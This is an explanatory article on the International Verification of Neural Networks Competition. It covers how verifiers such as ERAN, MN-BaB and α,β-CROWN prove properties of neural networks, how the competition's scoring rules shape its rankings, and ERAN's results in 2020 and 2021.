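# ETH Zurich's verifiers and α,β-CROWN in the Verification of Neural Networks Competition

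## What the verifiers prove and what the competition tests

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between programs that try to determine by mathematical proof whether a trained neural network behaves as it should. A verifier has to cover every input in a region, usually infinitely many, while ordinary testing checks a finite number. ETH Zurich has entered two verifiers, ERAN and MN-BaB. α,β-CROWN comes from a group of mostly American universities.

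Proof is needed because changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can change the label a neural network gives it. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give such altered images, called "adversarial examples", as the reason for analysing networks rigorously before using them where safety is at stake.

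### What a verifier receives and returns

A verifier receives an *instance*, the competition's term for a network, a property and a time limit. The property has an input condition, which defines a region of inputs, and an output condition, which the network's output must satisfy for every input in that region. The verifier can report that the property is *verified*, meaning that no input in the region violates it, or *falsified*, in which case it should supply an input that does. If it can't establish either, it returns "unknown" or runs out of time.

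The competition's files specify each property by describing a counterexample, which is an input inside the region whose output breaks the output condition. If no such input exists, the description is unsatisfiable and the property holds. The results therefore label verified properties "unsat" and falsified ones "sat", terms that come from the study of logic solvers.

The commonest property is *local robustness*. An image classifier N computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Given an image x of class t and a distance ε, local robustness requires that

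arg maxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = t for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε.

The distance here is the largest change to any single pixel value, so all the pixels may change at once as long as none changes by more than ε. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a benchmark that used ε = 2/255 on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which allows each pixel value to move up or down by at most two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so even counting only whole steps, the region can contain 5 to the power of 3,072 images, too many to test one by one.

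Other properties concern control. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs (the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds) and five outputs, one score per piece of advice. The lowest score wins. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties for these networks, which the competition later adopted. The third concerns an intruder directly ahead and closing:

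- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and on a nearly opposite heading;
- the aircraft itself flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more;
- under these conditions "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

A counterexample would be an encounter of this kind in which the network advises the aircraft to continue as before. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault in encounters that were not simulated.

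The usefulness of a verdict depends on the property being checked. Katz and colleagues' second property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. They found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

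### Why exact answers are expensive

Verifiers generally reduce the question to the size of a single number. For robustness against one rival class, that number is the correct class's score minus the rival's, and the property holds if the difference stays above zero throughout the region. With ten classes there are nine such differences. A lower bound above zero on each difference is enough for a proof, so the verifier does not need to find the exact minimums.

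The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear parts. Most networks in the competition use the *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, which computes max(0, z). A neuron is active when its input is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs zero. If a verifier can show that a neuron stays active, or stays inactive, across the whole input region, the neuron is *stable* and the verifier can replace it with a linear function. A neuron is *unstable* if its input can be negative or positive within the region. Without unstable neurons, the network would be linear in the region and finding the minimum would be easy.

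Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so all known methods take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single layer. Fixing every ReLU as active or inactive leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The hard part is choosing the states, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

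Verifiers usually need far fewer case splits than the worst case of 2ⁿ, which is 2³⁰⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, proved the third property for all 42 networks they tried, using 52,080 case splits in total, or about 1,240 per network. Each proof took about 11 minutes on average.

This cost is why verifiers are divided into complete and incomplete ones. Both kinds aim to be *sound*, which means never reporting "verified" for a property that is false. A *complete* verifier would also settle every instance of its class if it had unlimited time, whereas an *incomplete* one may end with "unknown" however long it runs. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) note in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* that the standard way of achieving completeness limits this class to networks whose nonlinear parts consist of straight pieces,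 as the ReLU does. Since the competition sets a time limit, a complete verifier can also leave an instance unsettled.

### A small network, relaxed and then split

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show the difference. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For positive x, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so f(x) = x − x = 0. For negative x, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, and again f(x) = 0. (Katz and colleagues use a similar two-neuron network, whose output always equals its input, as their running example; f is the input minus that output.) The property to prove is that f exceeds −0.25. This is true because f is always 0, but a verifier has to derive it from bounds on the neurons.

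Both neurons are unstable, because their inputs, x and −x, each range from −1 to 1. The crudest method takes the worst value of every term separately. It sets x to −1, the first neuron to 1 and the second to 0, which gives a lower bound of −2.

A *linear relaxation* does better. It encloses each unstable neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and has the formula u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where the verifier may choose any slope α between 0 and 1. For l = −1 and u = 1 this becomes

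αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

To bound f from below, the verifier replaces each neuron with whichever line makes f smaller. The first neuron enters with a minus sign, so its upper line applies. The second enters with a plus sign, so its lower line applies, with z = −x. The result is

f(x) ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 − αx = (1/2 − α)x − 1/2.

At x = 0 the right-hand side equals −0.5 for every α, so no choice of slope can give a bound better than −0.5. Setting α = 1/2 makes the line flat and gives exactly this bound. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound falls to −1, which is why a verifier such as α,β-CROWN optimises its slopes.

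The best bound is therefore −0.5, which is below −0.25, so an incomplete verifier that relies on this relaxation must return "unknown". This result does not show whether the property is true. The same calculation would have proved the weaker property that f exceeds −0.6.

The loss comes from treating the neurons one at a time. At x = 0, the relaxation allows the first neuron to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0, which would make f = −0.5. No real input produces this pair of values, but each value is within its own neuron's limits. The triangle relaxation, which imposes the lower limits 0 and z together, does not exclude the pair either, but a joint constraint on the two neurons would.

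The network in this example always outputs zero, so it could be replaced by one with no neurons. Rewriting a network can remove the problem when there is a single input, but not always when there are more. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network can represent even the maximum of two numbers in a way that a single-neuron relaxation can analyse exactly.

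In trained networks the resulting gap can be very wide. When the α,β-CROWN team prepared an image benchmark for 2021, it tested one of the networks in two ways at ε = 2/255. A *PGD attack*, which follows the network's gradients in search of a violating input, failed to change the correct classification on 61.41% of images. CROWN, a fast incomplete method, proved robustness for 0.24%. The two methods left nearly all of that 61.41% undecided, because a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. Bak and colleagues report that the team halved ε for this network to keep the difficulty reasonable, which raised the figures to 69.75% and 23.28%.

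Splitting the interval at x = 0 removes the gap for f. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so both are stable and f(x) = x − x + 0 = 0. For x between −1 and 0, the first is inactive and the second active, so f(x) = x − 0 + (−x) = 0. The lower bound is 0 on both halves, which exceeds −0.25, and the halves together cover every permitted input, so the property is verified.

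*Branch and bound* is the systematic version of this step. The verifier computes a lower bound for the whole region and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, creates one subproblem in which the neuron is active and another in which it is inactive, and bounds each. It sets aside the subproblems it has proved and splits the rest again. It also runs inputs that seem likely to violate the property through the real network. A single violation ends the search, because the property is false exactly when it is false in at least one subproblem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Beta-CROWN* that splitting every unstable neuron guarantees completeness. Few instances would finish within the time limit if the verifier had to split them all, so the order of the splits and the quality of the bounds matter a great deal.

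In this example, the first neuron's input is x itself, so splitting the neuron cuts the input interval in two. Deeper in a network, the inputs that make a neuron active form a more complicated set, and the bounding method has to include the condition that the neuron is active as an extra constraint. Verifiers can also split the input region directly. This is practical for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but Ferrari and colleagues consider it inefficient for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, where splitting neurons works far better.

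### The competition and the three verifiers

VNN-COMP began in 2020 and has taken place every year since. The organisers announced on the VNN-COMP page that the first edition would have no rankings because the field was in its infancy, and they described the event mainly as a way to share and standardise test problems. Teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so the running times were not comparable.

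In 2021 the organisers began running the tools themselves, on rented Amazon cloud machines of equal cost, and required common file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. They added a common format for counterexamples in 2022. Instances are grouped into *benchmarks*, sets of related problems whose time limits can total at most six hours. The ACAS Xu benchmark of 2021 had 186 instances with 116 seconds for each, although some had originally taken days. Tools earn points for correct answers, and every benchmark has equal weight in the total.

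Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, acknowledge that the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, lacked a well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. In December 2025, Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0, which has a formal grammar, on the competition's mailing list, vnn-list. The 2026 competition was the first to use it.

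ERAN and MN-BaB come from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich. Mark Niklas Müller, Gagandeep Singh (by then at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign), Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev entered ERAN in 2021. Claudio Ferrari, Müller, Nikola Jovanović and Vechev wrote MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound. Müller also co-wrote Brix and colleagues' history of the competition, and the SRI Lab paid for the teams' cloud testing in 2022. α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with fast bounding on graphics processors. Huan Zhang of Carnegie Mellon, Kaidi Xu of Northeastern and Shiqi Wang of Columbia were the lead contributors to the 2021 entry, with colleagues at their own universities and at UCLA. Zhang has since moved to Illinois, where he and the student Xiangru Zhong led the 2026 team.

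## How the competition turns results into a ranking

The organisers turn hundreds or thousands of verdicts into one ranking. They give each tool points for every instance, convert its points on each benchmark into a percentage of what the best tool earned there, and add up the percentages. The tool with the highest sum wins. A change in these rules can move a tool up or down the ranking even when its proofs stay the same.

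### Points for a single instance

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds an input that violates it. It earns nothing if it returns "unknown", crashes or runs out of time, and it loses far more than 10 points for a wrong answer.

In 2021, a tool that reported a violation earned 1 point instead of 10 if random tests or a simple adversarial attack had already found a violating input. The organisers dropped this distinction the next year, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists 10 points for every correct answer.

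Simple attacks have earned more points since then. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 152 of the 180 instances in the image-classification benchmark "cora", 127 of them by finding a violation. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that looks for violations only with a PGD attack, found 126 violations. Under the 2021 rule, most of these would probably have earned one point each.

The 2021 and 2022 competitions also rewarded speed. The fastest tool on an instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1. Times below one second counted as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal, so several tools could share the bonus for first place.

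In one ACAS Xu example from VNN-COMP's 2021 score files, the verifier nnenum, which Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University wrote for ordinary processors, proved the property in 7.4 seconds. The organisers subtracted 1.0 second for starting the program, recorded 6.4 seconds and awarded 12 points. Venus2, from Imperial College London, took 10.5 seconds and earned 11 points. α,β-CROWN took 64.8 seconds, about ten times as long as nnenum, and still earned 10. ERAN ran out of time and earned none.

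The speed bonus ended in 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) states that, unlike in previous years, all tools with the correct result within the time limit receive the same number of points. A 90-second proof now earns as much as a half-second one, provided the limit allows it.

| Result on one instance | 2021 | 2022 | Since 2023 |
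|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct violation | 10, or 1 if easy to find | 10 | 10 |
| Fastest correct answer | +2 | +2 | no bonus |
| Second-fastest correct answer | +1 | +1 | no bonus |
| Wrong answer | −100 | −100 | −150 |

### From points to a total

The organisers add up a tool's points on a benchmark and compare the sum with the best sum there:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) ÷ (the most points any tool earned).

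The best tool on each benchmark therefore gets 100, and a tool with negative points gets 0. A tool's overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores.

Dividing by the best tool's points gives benchmarks equal weight, however many instances they contain. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the smallest benchmark, cersyve, had 12 instances about the safety of control systems, and the largest, safeNLP, had 1,080 about classifying sentences. Each could add at most 100 points to a tool's total. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, settled 11 of the 12 cersyve instances, while the best tools settled all of them. PyRAT lost 8.3 points for the one it missed. If the best tool settles all of safeNLP, a tool that misses one instance there loses less than a tenth of a point.

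The tool that does best on a benchmark scores 100, even if it leaves some instances unsolved. One 2026 benchmark consists of image classifiers that remain hard to verify even though their training was meant to make them provably robust. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of its 60 instances and scored 100, while PyRAT settled 16 and scored 42.1. If α,β-CROWN had not entered, the top tool would have had 33 answers, and PyRAT's 16 would have scored 48.5.

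A tool that skips a benchmark gets zero for it, which favours tools that support many kinds of network. In 2021, nnenum had the highest score on ACAS Xu but entered only two other scored benchmarks, where it got 66.3 and 18.3. Its total of 184.6 put it eighth. A specialised verifier can therefore rank low overall and still be the best choice for its kind of problem.

Totals from different years are not comparable either, because the number of benchmarks changes. The maximum was 800 in 2021, with eight scored benchmarks, and 2,400 in the main track of 2026, with 24. α,β-CROWN won with 779.7 points in the first case and 2,344.0 in the second, both between 97 and 98% of the maximum.

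### Two scores from 2021, worked through

On the 186 ACAS Xu instances, nnenum proved 138 properties and found 47 violations. Random testing alone, which appears in the results as a separate entry called "randgen", found 28 violations and earned 28 points. The published totals fit exactly if those 28 were worth 1 point each to every tool that found them:

- nnenum earned 1,380 points for its proofs, 190 for the 19 harder violations and 28 for the easy ones, which makes 1,598. It was fastest, or tied for fastest, on 155 instances and second on two, for a bonus of 312. Its total was 1,910.
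- ERAN proved 125 properties and found 46 violations, which gave it 1,250 + 180 + 28 = 1,458 points. It was fastest on 24 instances, for a bonus of 48. Its total was 1,506.

No tool earned more points than nnenum, so its benchmark score was 100%, and ERAN's was 1,506 ÷ 1,910 = 78.8%. Without the speed bonus, ERAN would have scored 1,458 ÷ 1,598 = 91.2%. More than half of ERAN's deficit came from slower answers, and the rest came from the 14 instances that nnenum settled and ERAN did not. α,β-CROWN settled as many instances as nnenum, with the same split between proofs and violations, but scored 90.7% because it was fastest on just 67 instances.

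The speed bonus helped ERAN on cifar10-resnet, a benchmark with 72 image-robustness instances for residual networks, in which some connections bypass layers. None of the tools found a violation. α,β-CROWN proved 58 properties and received 43 bonus points, for a total of 623. ERAN proved only 43 but was fastest on 36 of them, which earned it 72 bonus points, for a total of 502 and a benchmark score of 80.6%. Without the bonus, ERAN would have had 430 points to α,β-CROWN's 580, for a benchmark score of 74.1%.

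Two tools could settle the same number of instances and still score differently because of speed. On verivital, a benchmark of handwritten-digit classifiers with pooling layers, ERAN and Imperial College's VeriNet each proved 51 properties and found seven violations. ERAN was fastest or tied for fastest 56 times and scored 98.4%, while VeriNet received no speed bonus and scored 82.4%.

The speed bonus also made α,β-CROWN's lead in 2021 look less complete than it was. If every correct answer had earned 10 points and speed had earned nothing, as now, α,β-CROWN would have had the most points, alone or tied, on all eight scored benchmarks, and the maximum total of 800.

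### Start-up time and the two third places

A verifier needs time to start before it can analyse anything. Loading TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and gaining access to a graphics processor can take about five seconds, according to Bak and colleagues. Some ACAS Xu proofs take less than one second, so start-up time would have decided which verifier was fastest had it counted. Müller and colleagues point out that in practice a user would usually start the verifier once and then analyse many instances.

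The organisers therefore ran every tool on trivial networks, took each tool's shortest running time on any instance as its start-up overhead, and subtracted that overhead from all the tool's times. In 2021 the overheads ranged from 0.2 seconds for Marabou to 52.2 seconds for RPM, a tool from Stanford. α,β-CROWN's overhead was 6.1 seconds.

This method failed for ERAN. It took 7.1 seconds to start when it used the graphics processor, but its team had shortened this to 3.7 seconds for the two benchmarks that ran without one. The organisers subtracted the shortest time, 3.7 seconds, on every benchmark. This left about 3.4 seconds of start-up in ERAN's times on the other benchmarks, enough to turn a one-second proof into one of more than four seconds and lose the bonus.

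With the single overhead figure, ERAN scored 581.1 points and finished fourth, 0.9 points behind OVAL, a verifier from the University of Oxford. After presenting the results, the organisers recalculated the scores with a separate overhead for each mode, following comments from tool authors. ERAN rose to third place with 643.4 points, ahead of OVAL with 581.8. ERAN's 62.3-point gain came entirely from the revised timing of answers it had already given.

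Bak and colleagues published both rankings and awarded third place to both ERAN and OVAL. The order under the single overhead also depended on how they treated disputed answers. Under the scoring of later years, which gives 10 points for every correct answer and no bonus, ERAN would have scored about 670 and OVAL about 594.

The organisers still measure start-up time, but since 2023 they have used it only to adjust the time limits. In 2026 the measured start-up times ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. An error of a few seconds in this measurement can now affect only instances that a tool finishes close to the limit.

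### Equal cost and tuning

Some verifiers run best on many ordinary processors and others on a graphics processor, so no single machine would suit them all. The organisers therefore let each team choose from several machines of about the same price, roughly three dollars an hour in 2021 and 2022. In 2022 the choice included:

- a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no graphics processor;
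- one with 8 virtual processors, 61 GB of memory and an Nvidia V100 graphics processor;
- one with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and an Nvidia A10G graphics processor.

Equal cost is a reasonable standard for someone deciding how to spend a computing budget, but it does not isolate the quality of an algorithm, because each result also depends on the machine. ERAN needs both a fast CPU and a fast GPU, and its team reported that the CPU held up the GPU on the 2021 GPU machine. The α,β-CROWN team also described that machine's CPUs as weak, though it still found them useful for some benchmarks. By 2026, ten of the 13 tools were running on the machine with the A10G GPU.

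Teams also choose their own settings, which may differ for each benchmark. In 2022 the MN-BaB team selected its tool's mode by hand for each benchmark or type of network. The usual mode was branch and bound over neurons, but MN-BaB could also split the input region or pass the whole problem to a MILP solver. It also switched between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The organisers require teams to fix all settings before the final test sets become public, to limit tuning to particular instances.

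A benchmark score therefore shows how well a verifier performs when its own developers set it up. Someone without their experience may get weaker results when applying the same tool to a new network. Vanderbilt University's NNV used one procedure for all properties in 2023, but its team began adapting it to each benchmark in 2024. The team behind George Mason University's NeuralSAT says the tool ran on the 2026 benchmarks without any tuning. Ladner and colleagues list reducing tuning among their aims for future competitions.

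### Who chooses the benchmarks

Anyone may propose a benchmark, and many proposals come from the competing teams. In 2021 the teams proposed seven of the eight scored benchmarks, all except ACAS Xu. Proposing a benchmark can help a team, since it knows its own networks well. The proposer also sets the time limit for each instance, which partly determines how difficult the benchmark is. SafeNLP allows 20 seconds per instance, while OVAL's 2021 benchmark allowed 720.

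The organisers have not always enforced the six-hour cap on a benchmark's combined time limits. Two main-track benchmarks in 2026 have combined limits of 11.5 and 15 hours.

The 2021 competition had one unscored benchmark and the 2023 competition had four. In 2024 the organisers introduced two tracks, each with its own scores and ranking (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). A benchmark enters the *regular* track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the *extended* track if it gets fewer votes but at least one.

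The regular track had 12 benchmarks in 2024 and the extended track had eight. In 2026 they had 24 and six, and the regular track contained 3,373 of the 3,618 instances.

Without voting, a benchmark that few tools can read could decide the main ranking, because every team whose tool doesn't support it would get zero. But voting also lets teams help choose the problems they are compared on, which gives each team a reason to vote only for benchmarks that suit its tool. The extended track limits this problem, because a hard or unusual benchmark needs only one supporter to count there.

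### Organisers who also compete

The competition's organisers have often entered it themselves. In 2021 all three were on teams that entered: Bak with nnenum, Taylor Johnson with NNV and Changliu Liu with a tool written in the programming language Julia. Their tools finished eighth, ninth and tenth.

Some organisers later belonged to the highest-placed teams. Mark Niklas Müller was an organiser in 2022 and a member of the MN-BaB team, which came second. Christopher Brix, another organiser that year, had entered his own verifier, Debona. In 2023 he was the first author of the organisers' report and a member of the winning α,β-CROWN team. In 2024 the team thanked him for helping to develop the verifier and noted that he had not worked directly on any of the competition's benchmarks.

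In 2026 six of the nine organisers had a tool in the competition. Bak took part in two entries, nnenum and the newer vibecheck, which came second. The field is small, and the people who know enough to run the competition tend to build verifiers themselves, but this means organisers can influence rules that affect their own results, such as the scoring and the choice of machines.

The organisers' main safeguard is openness. Teams discuss the rules and benchmarks in public on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The organisers publish the benchmarks, the scripts that run the tools, each tool's results and the scoring program. For 2021 they also published detailed logs and sent each team its results for review before calculating the ranking. Anyone can change a setting in the 2021 scoring program and see ERAN and OVAL swap places in the ranking. Since 2026 the software that runs the whole evaluation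 has been public, so teams can repeat the tests on their own servers.

These measures make it hard to miscount or to alter a result unnoticed. They protect less against a rule that happens to suit one tool, since everyone can apply such a rule correctly and get the same ranking.

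## ERAN's method and its results in 2020 and 2021

ERAN, short for ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, tries faster methods first and moves to slower ones only if they fail. It starts with an attack, which searches for an input that violates the property. If the attack finds nothing, ERAN uses a GPU to compute linear bounds. If those are too loose to prove the property, it builds a more precise optimisation problem and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver that runs on the CPU.

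### Bounds on the graphics processor

ERAN attacks with PGD and gets its bounds from DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method that Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2019. For every neuron, DeepPoly stores an upper and a lower linear bound in terms of earlier neurons, and the highest and lowest values the neuron can take.

DeepPoly finds these values by working backwards. It writes a neuron's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then replaces each output with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. This gives an expression in terms of the layer before that. DeepPoly repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain, whose ranges are known. It also evaluates the expression at every layer and keeps the tightest result.

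DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −1 for the small network f(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The best slopes would give a tighter bound of −0.5, but DeepPoly sets the slope of the line that bounds each ReLU from below to 0 or 1 and does not optimise it.

Each substitution is a matrix multiplication. A network with n layers of up to N neurons needs on the order of n²N³ operations, so doubling the width multiplies the work by eight. ERAN runs these multiplications with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for Nvidia graphics processors. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Christoph Müller, not Mark Niklas Müller of the ERAN team, with Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways GPUPoly saves time. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on a small patch of the previous layer, so GPUPoly multiplies only the entries for that patch. It also stops refining a neuron's bounds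 once they show that the neuron is stable.

On a handwritten-digit classifier with 88,000 neurons, these changes and the faster hardware cut the median time per image from 271 seconds to 0.27. Both versions proved robustness for the same 428 of 495 images. The GPU was an Nvidia V100, the same type as in the 2021 competition's GPU machine. But some networks remained slow. A residual network with 558,000 neurons, trained against PGD attacks, took 397 seconds per image.

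GPUPoly also protects its proofs against rounding errors. It replaces each coefficient with a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, and it accounts for the network doing its additions in any order. Müller and colleagues report that this doubles memory use and more than doubles the number of operations.

In Bak and colleagues' report, the ERAN team estimates a larger slowdown for its 2021 entry. By its estimate, sound arithmetic takes four times as many operations, and 64-bit numbers are up to 16 times slower than 32-bit ones on some GPUs, so the calculation can be up to 64 times slower. The slowdown should be much smaller on the V100, which runs 64-bit calculations at about half its 32-bit speed, according to Nvidia's specifications. The sound arithmetic covers everything up to the linear-programming solver, but not the solver itself.

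### Constraints on several neurons at once

When the GPU bounds are too loose, ERAN can add multi-neuron constraints, which limit several neurons jointly. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) arranges the unstable neurons of a layer into many small, overlapping groups, with three neurons per group in its experiments. The two neurons of f are enough to show the procedure. Their inputs are x and −x, with x between −1 and 1, and their outputs are y₁ and y₂.

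1. *Bound the inputs jointly.* PRIMA limits each input separately and also limits their sums and differences. Here the sum of the inputs is x + (−x) = 0.
2. *Split at zero.* For positive x, the outputs are y₁ = x and y₂ = 0. For negative x, they are y₁ = 0 and y₂ = −x.
3. *Enclose both cases.* PRIMA computes a convex shape that contains every combination of inputs and outputs from the two cases. The smallest such shape is a flat triangle whose corners, written as (x, y₁, y₂), are (−1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0).

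Every point of this triangle satisfies y₁ − y₂ = x, which is the joint constraint

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

Since f = x − (y₁ − y₂), the constraint gives f = x − x = 0. The linear program therefore finds the exact lower bound of 0 and proves that f exceeds −0.25, without splitting the problem into subproblems. The triangle still allows some impossible points, such as both neurons outputting 0.5 at x = 0, but the two errors cancel in f.

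The joint limits on the inputs are essential. If the only limits were that each input lies between −1 and 1, the verifier would have to allow for every pair of inputs in that range, and the best convex shape would be no tighter than separate triangle relaxations for the two neurons.

In real layers, computing the smallest convex shape for a single group of four ReLUs takes several minutes, while PRIMA finds an approximation in less than 50 milliseconds. The approximation always contains the exact shape, so the proofs remain sound. For groups of three in one test network, PRIMA was about 200 times faster than the exact calculation and produced a quarter as many constraints, which made the linear program easier to solve.

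PRIMA improved the results most on networks with ordinary training, which are hard to verify. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons each, DeepPoly proved robustness for about 16% of the first 1,000 test images. PRIMA, with the refinement described below, proved it for 51%, taking an average of 159 seconds per image.

### Tighter neuron bounds and a partial MILP

ERAN can also narrow the range of each neuron's input by using the solver to compute the smallest and largest values that the constraints so far allow. For an input between −1 and 1, the upper line of the relaxation passes through 0.5 at zero. If the solver lowers the upper bound to 0.2, the line's value at zero drops to about 0.17. If the upper bound is zero or less, the neuron is stable and needs no relaxation.

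The most precise step is a MILP encoding. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output y, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, these constraints force y = z, and when a = 0, they force y = 0. Encoding every neuron this way makes the problem exact, but solving it can take exponential time. ERAN therefore encodes only some of the neurons this way and leaves the others relaxed.

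The lower bound on f depends on which neuron is encoded exactly. Encoding only the first neuron exactly is enough to prove that f is at least 0. When that neuron is active, f = x − x + y₂ = y₂, which is at least 0. When it is inactive, f = x + y₂, which is also at least 0 because y₂ is never below −x. Encoding the second neuron exactly and relaxing the first leaves the lower bound at −0.5.

In their experiments on fully connected networks, Müller and colleagues used the MILP encoding to tighten the bounds in the second ReLU layer. They found that encoding more layers took too long. In convolutional networks, they encoded some neurons in the last one or two fully connected layers.

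Gurobi solves a MILP with a form of branch and bound, trying both values of the binary variables and bounding each case. ERAN therefore used branch and bound in 2021, but through a general-purpose solver on the CPU.

### Complete and incomplete modes

ERAN's incomplete mode ran the attack and then increasingly precise methods. The team chose one series of methods for each benchmark and applied it to every instance. According to the team, ERAN could therefore finish the series early without a proof, even though a more computationally intensive method might have found one in the remaining time. ERAN also had a complete mode, in which it produced concrete counterexamples itself.

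Bak and colleagues do not record which mode ERAN used on each benchmark. ERAN must have used the incomplete mode on at least half the instances of the benchmark called eran, because half of them involve networks with the sigmoid, a smooth curve that a MILP cannot encode exactly. The report does show that ERAN ran without the GPU on two benchmarks, eran and ACAS Xu.

### The 2020 edition

ERAN took part in the first competition, which was unranked. Eight teams tested their tools on five benchmarks, which covered fully connected networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons and convolutional networks that classify digits and photographs. Brix and colleagues note that only one team entered every category.

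In 2020, ERAN competed without GPU bounds or PRIMA, which were both part of its later pipeline. All the teams used only CPUs that year, and PRIMA did not appear until March 2021. Singh and colleagues had published an earlier method for joint ReLU constraints in 2019.

In 2021 the organisers reused two of the 2020 photograph classifiers, along with a larger network, in the unscored benchmark cifar2020. ERAN found 43 violations on it, more than any other tool, but proved only 107 properties, compared with 148 for α,β-CROWN, 146 for OVAL and 139 for VeriNet.

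### The 2021 results

In 2021 ERAN shared third place with OVAL after the organisers corrected its start-up times. The scores below include that correction, and the last two columns count results on the eight scored benchmarks.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 779.7 | 441 | 135 |
| 2 | VeriNet | 705.0 | 403 | 133 |
| 3 (shared) | ERAN | 643.4 | 372 | 134 |
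| 3 (shared) | OVAL | 581.8 | 315 | 134 |
| 5 | Marabou | 339.0 | 261 | 103 |
| 6 | Debona | 201.9 | 210 | 70 |
| 7 | Venus2 | 189.2 | 203 | 63 |
| 8 | nnenum | 184.6 | 175 | 60 |
| 9 | NNV | 57.2 | 135 | 0 |
| 10 | NV.jl | 48.1 | 86 | 11 |
| 11 | RPM | 25.4 | 28 | 44 |
| 12 | DNNF | 24.3 | 0 | 55 |

DNNF, from the University of Virginia, only searches for violations, so it could not earn points for proofs.

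ERAN found 134 violations to α,β-CROWN's 135, but 69 fewer proofs. Apart from the speed bonus, nearly all the difference in their scores came from true properties that ERAN could not prove. The next table shows where those 69 proofs were missing.

| Benchmark | Networks | ERAN's proofs | α,β-CROWN's proofs | ERAN's violations | ERAN's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verivital | digits, with pooling layers | 51 | 53 | 7 | 98.4% |
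| marabou-cifar10 | photographs, convolutional | 0 | 1 | 52 | 98.1% |
| mnistfc | digits, fully connected | 34 | 49 | 22 | 84.7% |
| cifar10-resnet | photographs, residual | 43 | 58 | 0 | 80.6% |
| nn4sys | database indexes | 67 | 70 | 4 | 80.2% |
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 125 | 138 | 46 | 78.8% |
| eran | digits, ReLU and sigmoid | 46 | 60 | 1 | 70.1% |
| oval21 | photographs, convolutional | 6 | 12 | 2 | 52.4% |

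ERAN earned its two highest scores, on verivital and marabou-cifar10, in different ways. On verivital, its bounds worked well, and it proved 51 properties of small networks with average-pooling or max-pooling layers, only two fewer than the winner. On marabou-cifar10, it proved nothing and earned all its points from 52 violations, so its 98.1% score is evidence of a good attack but not of good bounds. The marabou-cifar10 networks had ordinary training and were easy to attack, and only one tool proved any of their properties.

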